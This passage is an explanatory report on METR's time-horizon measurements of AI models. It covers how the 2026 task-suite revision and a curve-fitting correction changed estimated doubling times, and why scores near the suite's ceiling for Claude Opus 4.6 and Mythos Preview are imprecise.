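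Tests elsewhere suggest that newer models' overall scores depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with a simple scaffold and three more elaborate ones. None of the elaborate scaffolds raised any model's pass rate above its result with the simple one, and in five of the 12 comparisons the elaborate scaffold did significantly worse.

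A model's time horizon can change even if its overall score doesn't. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences would probably appear between two runs with the same scaffold. On METR's suite, losing a pass on a 30-minute task and gaining one on an eight-hour task would alter the fitted curve but not the number of passes.

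*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that testers who want to measure the model itself try it with several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions vary. Testers interested in the combination of model and scaffold can treat the scaffold as part of the system. METR's main chart shows one horizon per model, so readers cannot see from it how much a different scaffold would have changed that horizon.

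## What the new suite did to the doubling time

The revision left METR's long-run doubling time almost unchanged but shortened the estimate for recent years by about a fifth. In its TH1.1 announcement, METR compared the two suites over three periods. Doubling times are in days, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
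|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5 (stitched) | +0.4% | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] | −21% | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | −19% | 10.2 times | 17.4 times |

The trend lines run only through models that had the longest horizon when they came out. METR counts 17 such models on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1.

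The growth columns follow from the doubling times. A horizon that doubles every D days doubles 365/D times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D). A doubling time of 165.3 days gives 2.2 doublings a year and 4.6-fold annual growth, while 130.8 days gives 2.8 doublings and 6.9-fold growth.

METR describes progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid". The doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings in a given time and a yearly growth factor that is 50% higher. A reader who took METR's phrase to mean 20% more doublings a year would calculate a doubling time of 138 days instead of 131.

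Claude Opus 4.5's new horizon of 320 minutes is about five doublings short of one month of human work (167 hours). Those doublings would take 27 months at the old rate for models since 2023 and 21 months at the new one.

The revision also widened the gap between recent and long-run rates of progress. On TH1, the time horizon doubled 18% more often per year for models since 2023 than for the whole series since 2019, close to the 20% that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had reported for 2023 to 2025. On TH1.1, it doubled 50% more often. The evidence that progress had sped up therefore became much stronger, while the headline doubling time stayed at about seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found a speedup in the TH1.1 data.

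### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 on each suite

Applying the two-model calculation to GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows where the shorter doubling time came from. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later.

On the old suite, the horizon grew about 26-fold, from 5.4 minutes to 138. That is 4.7 doublings (log₂ 25.6), or one every 188 days. On the new suite, it grew about 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 214. That is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. The models and dates are the same, so the 40-day difference comes entirely from the revised scores.

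Half of the difference comes from GPT-4. Updating only GPT-4's score or only GPT-5's gives a doubling time of 165 days. GPT-4's horizon fell 35% and GPT-5's rose 55%, and each change adds about 0.63 doublings because the trend depends on ratios. Dividing the starting horizon by 1.54 has about the same effect as multiplying the final one by 1.55.

GPT-5 had the largest rise of any model in METR's table, so this pair exaggerates the effect somewhat. For GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 151. Opus 4.5's score rose by only 11%, and the drop in GPT-4's score accounts for about four-fifths of the extra growth.

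### Why the long-run doubling time hardly moved

The stitched trend uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The course page *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's TH1 data, lists them as 2.4, 8.9 and 36.3 seconds. These values largely determine the slope of both the old and stitched trend lines.

The slope of a fitted line is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is a model's release date, x̄ is the average release date and yᵢ is the logarithm of the model's horizon. When METR revises a horizon, the slope changes in proportion to how far that model's date lies from the average date. A point in the middle of the period can move a long way without tilting the line, while a point at either end tilts it a lot.

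METR's announcement gives old and new scores for six models that each had the longest horizon when released: the two GPT-4 versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting one line to these six, and another to the six plus the three early GPT models, gives these doubling times in days.

| Models in the fit | Old scores | New scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models since 2023 | 172 | 137 | −20% |
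| The same six, plus GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 193 | 189 | −2% |

These small fits are close to METR's own results, which use more models. Adding three unchanged points cuts the effect of the revision from 20% to 2%.

The average release date explains most of this. For the six recent models it is late October 2024, almost 20 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 is therefore at the far end of the line, and the drop in its estimate makes the line much steeper. With the early models included, the average moves back to the end of May 2023, 11 weeks after GPT-4's release, so the same drop lowers the middle of the line and hardly changes its slope. The revised scores of the 2025 models still steepen the line, but three unchanged points, the earliest from 2019, limit the effect.

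METR notes that the stitched trend looks slightly less linear than the old one and fits slightly less well. The lower GPT-4 scores and higher 2025 scores bend the series, and a single line averages over the bend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post reanalysing METR's results, also found a visible kink after joining the two data releases, which a single smooth trend fitted poorly.

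The near-perfect match between 195.8 and 196.5 days is not good evidence that the two suites agree, because the most influential points could not change, which made a large difference unlikely. It is also weak evidence that either estimate is accurate. In a note from the week before the release, METR wrote that it does not matter for the result whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, since the slope is similar either way. In the nine-model fit, those two values give doubling times of 170 and 192 days. That difference is small for a trend covering nearly seven years, but it is about 30 times the 0.7 days between METR's two estimates.

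The stitched trend also relies on a 36-second horizon meaning the same on the old suite as on the new one. That assumption is fairly safe for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their horizons rest on the very short SWAA tasks, which METR kept. It is less clear for GPT-3.5, whose horizon lies near the point where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. If GPT-3.5's horizon had fallen by 35% on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, the nine-model doubling time would be 187 days instead of 189. If all three early horizons had fallen that much, it would be 178. Re-running the early models could plausibly have shortened the long-run doubling time by a few per cent, but probably not by a fifth.

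### Whether the change since 2023 is real

The comparison since 2023 uses a different set of models for each suite, though METR says the sets mostly overlap. Without the three early GPT models, the TH1 line has 14 models and the TH1.1 line has 11. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, had the longest horizon on the old suite when it came out, but METR had not yet tested it on the new one.

The missing models are probably not the cause of the change. The six-model fit uses the same models with both sets of scores, so a difference in models cannot explain the 20% fall in its doubling time, which is almost the same as METR's 21%. The six are a convenience sample, chosen because METR published both scores for them.

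The new figure has also been stable across estimates that use the new suite. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted all the TH1.1 models at once, with a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, or about 131 days (95% range 3.7 to 5.1 months). Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, lists METR's fitted values as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, with data up to April 2026. By then METR had added several models and corrected its fitting method. A different method and a later set of models each moved the recent doubling time by a day or two, whereas the change of suite moved it by 34 days. However, all of these estimates use the same tasks, so they cannot show whether the new tasks are a better sample than the old ones.

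The source of the change is another reason for caution. In the six-model fit, lower scores for the two GPT-4 models account for 73% of the steepening of the line, and higher scores for the four 2025 models account for the other 27%. The November 2023 GPT-4 alone accounts for 40%. Both GPT-4 scores are between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that task difficulty barely changes. GPT-4's fall is therefore a small change in measured ability, but on a logarithmic axis it counts as much as GPT-5's rise.

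This does not apply to the trend since 2024, because both GPT-4 versions came out in 2023. The doubling time for that trend still fell by 19%, from 108.9 days to 88.6, so the GPT-4 scores alone do not explain the shortening. METR gives no confidence interval for either figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already expressed low confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because it rested on seven frontier models. The current pace of growth, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put at 10 to 17 times a year, is therefore the least certain result of the three comparisons.

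### Why the old interval is a poor test of the new figure

The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 130.8 days, falls just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old estimate of 165.3 days falls outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. Whether the two estimates appear to agree therefore depends on which interval one uses.

Neither interval suits the question. Like the intervals around single horizons, both show how much the result would vary if METR drew a whole new suite, but METR points out that the two suites share many tasks.

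An opinion poll works the same way. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and reports a margin of error of three points. If a second poll of 1,000 different people comes out three points higher, the difference could easily be chance. But if the pollster re-interviews the same people, with a few replaced and some new ones added, the sampling error is largely the same both times and should mostly cancel out. A three-point change would then need another explanation, such as the new people being unlike the rest.

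A rough calculation shows how much this matters for METR's suites. It is easier to do in doublings per year, where the old estimate is 2.21, the new one is 2.79 and the gap is 0.58. METR's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.28 for the old estimate (s₁) and 0.29 for the new one (s₂). If each estimate behaves like an average over its tasks, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

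√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂), with ρ = m / √(n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks in the two suites and m is the number they share. The more tasks they share, the larger the correlation ρ and the smaller the gap that chance can produce.

The 66 SWAA tasks are too short to have much effect on the horizons of models since 2023, so it makes sense to leave them out. That leaves 104 tasks in the old suite and 162 in the new one, with 89 in common. METR altered 53 of the tasks it carried over. If none of the 53 are SWAA tasks, only 36 of the 89 are unchanged.

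| Tasks treated as shared | Correlation ρ | Typical gap from chance | Chance of a gap of 0.58 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as the intervals assume | 0 | 0.41 | 15% |
| 36 unchanged tasks | 0.28 | 0.34 | 9% |
| All 89 carried-over tasks | 0.69 | 0.23 | 1% |

If the two suites shared no tasks, a change as large as METR's would be unremarkable, but if all the carried-over tasks count as the same, chance would rarely produce it. The answer is probably in between, because a task with a corrected description is only partly the same task. The 1% figure is also too low, because almost all the runs are new and this adds some variation that the calculation leaves out. The calculation doesn't show whether the suites measure different trends, but it does show that the old interval made the revision look more ordinary than it was.

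The intervals also don't account for METR's own explanation, that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because they are calculated as if every resampled suite came from the same population. A shift caused by that difference can be systematic even if it falls well inside the interval.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. If a suite's tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. The paper therefore reports more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon. The January revision, however, did not shift all the horizons in the same direction. It lowered those of the GPT-4 models and raised those of the 2025 models, which changed the slope.

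Errors in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could cause a similar distortion. In its January note, METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a systematic error could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. TH1.1 has more than twice as many of these tasks as TH1, and they affect the horizons of the 2025 models far more than those of GPT-4. If overestimated lengths had made GPT-5's new horizon 20% too long, the correct doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be 155 days instead of 148. METR's intervals don't account for this kind of error either.

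## March 2026: a fitting error is corrected for every model

The doubling times that METR published in January also contained a small error unrelated to tasks or software. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program penalized the slope β when fitting each model's curve, which made the curves too shallow. METR corrected the error by refitting the curves to its recorded results, without running any model again. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, published 11 days earlier, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

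### The penalty on the slope

The program should have searched for the values of h and β that make a model's recorded results most likely. Instead, as METR explained in its March post on modelling assumptions, it searched for the values that maximise

C · Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

Here S is the share of a model's attempts at a task that passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and w is the task's weight. The sum is largest when the predictions match the results as closely as possible. Subtracting β² lowers the total more for steeper curves. The constant C sets how much the results count relative to this penalty, and METR's program used C = 10.

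Statisticians call a term like this regularisation. It is useful when a formula has so many adjustable numbers that it can match the noise in the data. METR's curve has only two per model, fitted to more than 200 tasks, so it needs regularisation much less. The penalty also pulls the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-second task. METR says this pull is not well motivated, but that pulling each model's slope towards the average slope could make sense.

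Any penalty of this form flattens the curve at least slightly. Lowering β a little from its best-fitting value barely worsens the fit but reduces the penalty, so the estimated β ends up below that value. The reduction is larger when the results only loosely constrain the slope, as they do for a model that passes most of the suite.

To remove the penalty's effect, METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the results. METR kept the term in the code because that was simpler than rewriting the program, and says it no longer has any practical effect.

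### Why a shallow curve moves horizons in different directions

The penalty applies to β but not to h, so the program sets h to the value at which the curve's average predicted success rate over the weighted tasks equals the model's actual average. Therefore, if flattening the curve raises its predicted success rate on some tasks, it must lower the rate on others.

In a made-up suite, five equally weighted tasks take people 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. A weak model has a true horizon of 4 minutes and a strong one 64 minutes, both with a slope of 1.44. In this example, a penalty halves both slopes to 0.72, an exaggeration to make the effect easy to see.

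| | Weak model, correct slope | Weak model, slope halved | Strong model, correct slope | Strong model, slope halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, 1 minute | 88% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 45% | 98% | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 12% | 23% | 88% | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 2% | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 256 minutes | 0% | 4% | 12% | 31% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% horizon | 4 min | 3.1 min | 64 min | 83 min |
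| 80% horizon | 1.5 min | 0.5 min | 24 min | 12 min |

The weak model fails most of the suite. Its flattened curve predicts too much success on long tasks, so it must predict too little on short ones to keep the average at 30%. The curve therefore drops below 50% earlier, and the estimated horizon is too short. The strong model passes most of the suite, so its flattened curve predicts too many failures on short tasks, offset by too many successes on long ones, and crosses 50% later. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes, in the middle of this suite, would keep the same 50% horizon.

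The 80% horizon fell for both models. A smaller β makes it a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon, h. For instance, it is 25% of h when β is 1 and 21% when β is 0.9. For a weak model, h also falls, which lowers the 80% horizon further. For a strong model, h rises, which offsets part of the drop.

METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on models in between, and had generally lowered 80% horizons. For the strongest models, removing it therefore lowered the headline 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The correction changed the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, while the opposite was true for 80% horizons.

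### The two scores of Claude Opus 4.6

METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. The news site Aigazine reported it as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of six to nearly 98 hours. Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR, reported the new score in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on 5 March, two days after the correction. The horizon was now about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A later METR post gives the corrected horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes.

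| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% horizon | Published 20 February | Corrected 3 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | about 14.5 hours | about 12 hours | −17% |
| Lower end of interval | about 6 hours | 5.3 hours | −12% |
| Upper end of interval | about 98 hours | 66 hours | −33% |

The upper end fell most, which fits the mechanism. Flattening a curve pushes its 50% point outwards more when that point lies further beyond the middle of the suite, and the upper end comes from the resamples where the point is furthest out.

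The first interval included the corrected score, but it would not have revealed the mistake, because the same penalty distorted the fit to every resample.

The 17% fall, from 14.5 hours to 12, is small next to the roughly twofold uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It removes about a quarter of a doubling, or only about five weeks of progress at the rate METR estimated in January for models since 2023.

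The correction could still matter to a forecaster. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 was already close to 15 hours in February, when its estimate was 14.5. The corrected estimate of 12 hours was further away, but Cotra, who did not take the exact number literally, still concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

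### The effect on the doubling time

The correction should lengthen the doubling time, because it raises the horizons of weak models, which are mostly at the start of the trend, and lowers those of strong models at the end. The doubling time for 80% horizons should lengthen too, since those horizons rose more for early models than for recent ones.

Neither METR's post on modelling assumptions nor the update log on its results page gives a doubling time before and after the correction. Figures from two other sources differ in the expected direction. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* reported a doubling time of about 123 days alongside the uncorrected score. Dror Poleg's chart, with data up to April, lists about 129 days for models since 2023. The six-day gap does not measure the correction's effect, because METR added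 models in between and AI Newspaper Today does not say which models its trend line covers.

The two-model calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the correction changed the doubling time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.6 followed about 1,060 days later. The horizon doubled every 133 days between them using the uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and every 138 days using the corrected 12 hours. GPT-4's horizon should also have risen a little, and a rise of 10% would make the doubling time 140 days. By this estimate, the correction lengthened the doubling time by around 5%, whereas the change of suite had shortened it by 21%. METR's fitted value may differ because it depends on all the frontier models.

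The reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also suggests that the effect is small. It did not use METR's penalised curves, but its doubling time almost matched METR's January estimate. The comparison does not include Opus 4.6, whose horizon changed by more hours than any other model's.

### Correcting an error and changing the measure

The correction changed Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 hours. Both figures come from the same tasks, runs and human times, and only the arithmetic differs, so the corrected figure replaces the old one. GPT-4's horizons on the old and new suites, by contrast, measure its performance on different sets of tasks, so the old horizon is still useful to anyone interested in the original 170 tasks.

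METR's own test gives some support to the objection that a penalty on the slope is just another modelling choice. For each model, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The penalised curves did about as well as the corrected ones, so this test does not show that the old fit was wrong and would not have exposed the mistake.

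It can be called an error because METR defines its horizons by the curve that makes the recorded results most likely, and the program was calculating something else. The penalty also had no sensible rationale, and it distorted the trend by pushing weak and strong models apart. METR treats other ways of fitting the curve as reasonable alternatives, and it has not replaced its published horizons with the ones they produce.

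The same penalty affected the horizons METR had published before March. Both columns of its January comparison between suites come from penalised fits, as do the doubling times calculated from them. Much of the distortion probably cancels in a comparison of the old suite with the new, because it affects both, but it does not cancel when a January score is compared with a corrected one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a January horizon of 320 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.7 times as long when both scores include the penalty, and 2.2 times as long when only Opus 4.5's does. Removing the penalty from both would probably give a ratio between these two, because Opus 4.5's horizon should also fall, but by a smaller proportion.

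This mixture appeared almost immediately in Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post. In the forum copy, one footnote reports the correction to Opus 4.6 with both of its scores, while another gives Opus 4.5's horizon as about 5 hours 20 minutes, which is the January figure.

### How the correction spread

METR corrected its numbers before it explained the correction in detail. The 3 March entry in its update log is a single sentence about "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" and does not specify which scores changed, in which direction or by how much. METR's progress report for December to February briefly mentions "a modelling error correction" and links to a thread on X. On 20 March, METR published the formula, the two values of C and a chart comparing old and new horizons for all models in its post on modelling assumptions, which it credits to Alexander Barry.

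Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the corrected score of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in an April forecast of the next model's horizon. A course page, *METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation*, tells students to start from "a horizon of 14 hours" and adjust it downwards for their own tasks, and that number is probably the uncorrected score. The February news stories accurately reported what METR had published, but a reader who finds one through a search has no reason to suspect that the score has changed.

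Fithian describes METR's original fit as logistic regression without mentioning the penalty. That description matches the corrected program but not the one that produced the 2025 scores.

MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%* reversed the direction of the error. It describes the regularisation of the slope as a flaw and claims that a fit with one slope for all models would raise the published numbers by 35%. METR found that the regularisation penalty had made the 50% horizons of recent models too long, including the one that made Opus 4.6 famous. The reasonable alternative curves it tried shortened them further, by up to 35%. The claim is closer to the truth for 80% horizons, which the penalty had made too short.

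## Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview: scores at the top of the suite

The March correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The new figure is still imprecise because the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest ones.

When METR released the enlarged suite on 29 January 2026, it said that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks, and it soon called the suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, a little over three months after the release, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

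### What a measurement ceiling does

On most benchmarks, scores bunch together near the maximum once models become good enough. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so nobody can score much higher without cheating.

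A time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as a very wide confidence interval. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that a very strong model usually fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon, and the suite has tasks up to 30 times that length. The longest tasks METR has given Opus 4.6 are only 2.5 times its horizon. The upper end of its interval is 66 hours, more than twice the length of any of those tasks.

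The missing long tasks also give short tasks too much influence. The fitting procedure penalizes a curve according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.69 to the penalty, and a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9. Strong models do sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the large penalties for those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Many failures on 50-hour or 100-hour tasks would count against such a curve. Because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, METR notes, the data do not meaningfully constrain the right-hand end of the curve.

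This is why Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass.

### How much the curve matters

METR's standard method gives each model its own slope. An alternative is to fit a single slope for all models, which stops a few odd failures from flattening one model's curve. For Opus 4.6, this lowers the horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The table compares the success rates that the two curves predict. The slopes, and the horizon for the shared-slope curve, are calculated from other figures in METR's March post.

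| Task length | Own slope (0.60), horizon 12 hours | Shared slope (0.84), horizon 8 hours 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The curves almost agree at four hours but diverge for shorter and longer tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. On those five, the total number of successes the curves predict differs by about half a success, too little to tell from the results which curve is right.

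The short tasks and the other models' results give some reason to prefer the shared slope. It did better than every other method in METR's test on left-out task families, and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Fithian's more flexible curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve for the strongest models. However, all three versions assume a common slope, so their agreement does not support METR's 12-hour estimate.

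METR tried about ten other methods of estimating the horizons. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by only about 6%. Others used curves with thicker tails, or averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length without assuming any formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 were the most sensitive to the choice of method.

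### How much a few tasks matter

A model could have seen the 34 public tasks in training, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop came almost entirely from the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Each of these tasks counts as eight hours long, close to the point where Opus 4.6's curve crosses 50%, so they strongly affect its horizon.

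METR asked Anthropic about the results, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's statement, and it would still be true if Anthropic had trained the model on similar problems. But RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimisation, such as making a program faster, and METR points out that Opus 4.6 does especially well at such work elsewhere too. METR treats the passes as legitimate. The 7-hour figure therefore shows how heavily the score depends on a few tasks, rather than correcting it.

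| Method for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 11 h 59 min | |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h | −25% |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Public tasks left out and one slope for all models | about 5 h 45 min | −52% |

The last row, also calculated from other figures in METR's post, combines two choices that METR considers reasonable and halves the horizon. The result is still within METR's published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. That interval allows for a different selection of tasks but not for a different curve.

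Every change in the table lowers the score, but a different set of tasks could also raise it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original 14.5-hour estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

### Two counts of the long tasks

In its January announcement, METR counted 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in March, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take longer than eight hours.

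Most of the difference probably comes from tasks of exactly eight hours, which METR's count includes and Cotra's does not. Leaving out the five RE-Bench tasks reduces METR's count from 31 to 26. The remaining difference of seven may come from HCAST tasks that an expert estimated at a round eight hours, or from tasks that Cotra did not classify as software engineering.

Opus 4.6 solved 14 of Cotra's 19 tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. It had mixed results on the other ten and never solved the remaining five. If it passed half its attempts on the ten mixed tasks, its average success rate on all 19 would be 47%, compared with the 74% of tasks it solved at least once. METR's curve predicts between 37% and 56% for tasks of eight to 30 hours, so the results fit a horizon of roughly 12 hours, and they fit a horizon of eight hours almost as well.

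Almost all the evidence for an upper limit on Opus 4.6's horizon comes from its failures on these few tasks. A model that solved two or three more of them would have a much longer estimated horizon, with even less evidence for its upper limit.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026, before Anthropic launched the model on 7 April. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said measurements in this range are unstable because the suite has few tasks of 16 hours or more, and that it would not give precise estimates above that length.

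METR's data still contain a point estimate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether people use AI to build software they would once have bought, gives the longest horizon in METR's series as 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. That date fits Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours.

"At least 16 hours" means that the estimate falls above the range where METR trusts its suite. It is not a statistical lower bound. METR's interval reaches down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could be well under 16 hours.

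Another reason for caution is that METR tested an early version of the model. Alexander Barry, whom METR credits with its post on modelling assumptions, wrote in a forum comment that this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched. The score therefore probably understates what the launched model can do, even apart from the suite's limits.

Mythos Preview has a longer horizon than Opus 4.6 but a narrower interval. The upper end of its interval is about three times the point estimate, compared with more than five times for Opus 4.6. A likely reason is that its curve is steeper and so crosses 50% at a more definite point. The two Mythos horizons imply a slope of about 0.8, while Opus 4.6 has a slope of 0.6. Mythos Preview probably failed fewer easy tasks, so its narrower interval doesn't mean that the suite measured its long-task ability any better.

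### Six months without a new score

METR added no more models to the chart between 8 May and 20 November. In August, the chart had no score for any model released after April. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which last checked the data on 12 October, describes the series as no longer actively updated. By that date, the models without a horizon included GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all released in September.

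On its results page, METR cites limited capacity as a general reason for missing models and says it publishes a horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in. It does not name saturation as the reason for any particular gap. But a stronger model than Mythos Preview would have scored above 16 hours on the old suite, where METR no longer gives precise estimates.

The gap was long compared with the pace of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* fitted a doubling time of 129 days to METR's frontier models since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in May would have grown to about 46 hours by 20 November, longer than any task in the suite. The chart's flat end in 2026 reflects a gap in measurement, so it is not evidence of whether progress slowed.

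Adding longer tasks to the suite was expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. Fithian adds that nobody knows whether difficulty for AI keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, so extending the existing curve cannot replace longer tasks. METR added longer tasks on 20 November, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

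### Using a score near the ceiling

A score near the ceiling is useful as a lower bound, and the lower end of its interval is a safer bound than the headline figure. That lower end is 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 hours for the early Mythos Preview. Both bounds are informative, since METR's longest published horizon in January was 5 hours 20 minutes, for Opus 4.5.

The scores can also rank models when the gap between them is large. METR said in January that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, because the models' results are correlated. It also said that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 1.5 times Opus 4.6's, and its 80% horizon is about 2.7 times as long (around three hours compared with 70 minutes). The 80% comparison is better evidence that Mythos Preview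 is stronger, because the suite has many more tasks of one to three hours than of 16 hours. METR said that the suite could still identify a much more capable model, but not measure precisely how far ahead it was.

These scores cannot show how fast horizons are doubling now. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The doubling time is about two months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, about four months if it is 8 hours 20 minutes, and nearly six months if it is 7 hours 11 minutes. These figures are rough because the alternative methods would also slightly change Opus 4.5's horizon. Still, depending on the method, progress appears to have either sped up sharply since 2025 or slowed slightly. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

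Mythos Preview is even less useful for this purpose. Its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the 129-day rate. METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line, so Mythos Preview appears on the chart but does not affect the published doubling time.

The trend since 2023 depends less on any one score. Using the 7-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 instead of the 12-hour one lengthens the doubling time since the first GPT-4 by only about a tenth, from 138 days to 153, because the trend covers three years. An error of the same size can triple a doubling time calculated from the last two models.

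## Human completion times: measured, estimated and revised

Scores near the ceiling are also uncertain because METR has timed hardly anyone on the suite's longest tasks. Every score depends on the tasks' human times, so changing some of those times, as METR did for 26 tasks in January 2026, shifts the fitted curve for every model on that suite.

### How METR sets a task's length

For the HCAST tasks, METR's human baseliners work in the same environment as the models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports about 460 attempts. METR discarded failures and attempts with other problems, such as forbidden use of AI tools, which left 286 successes across 76 tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task.

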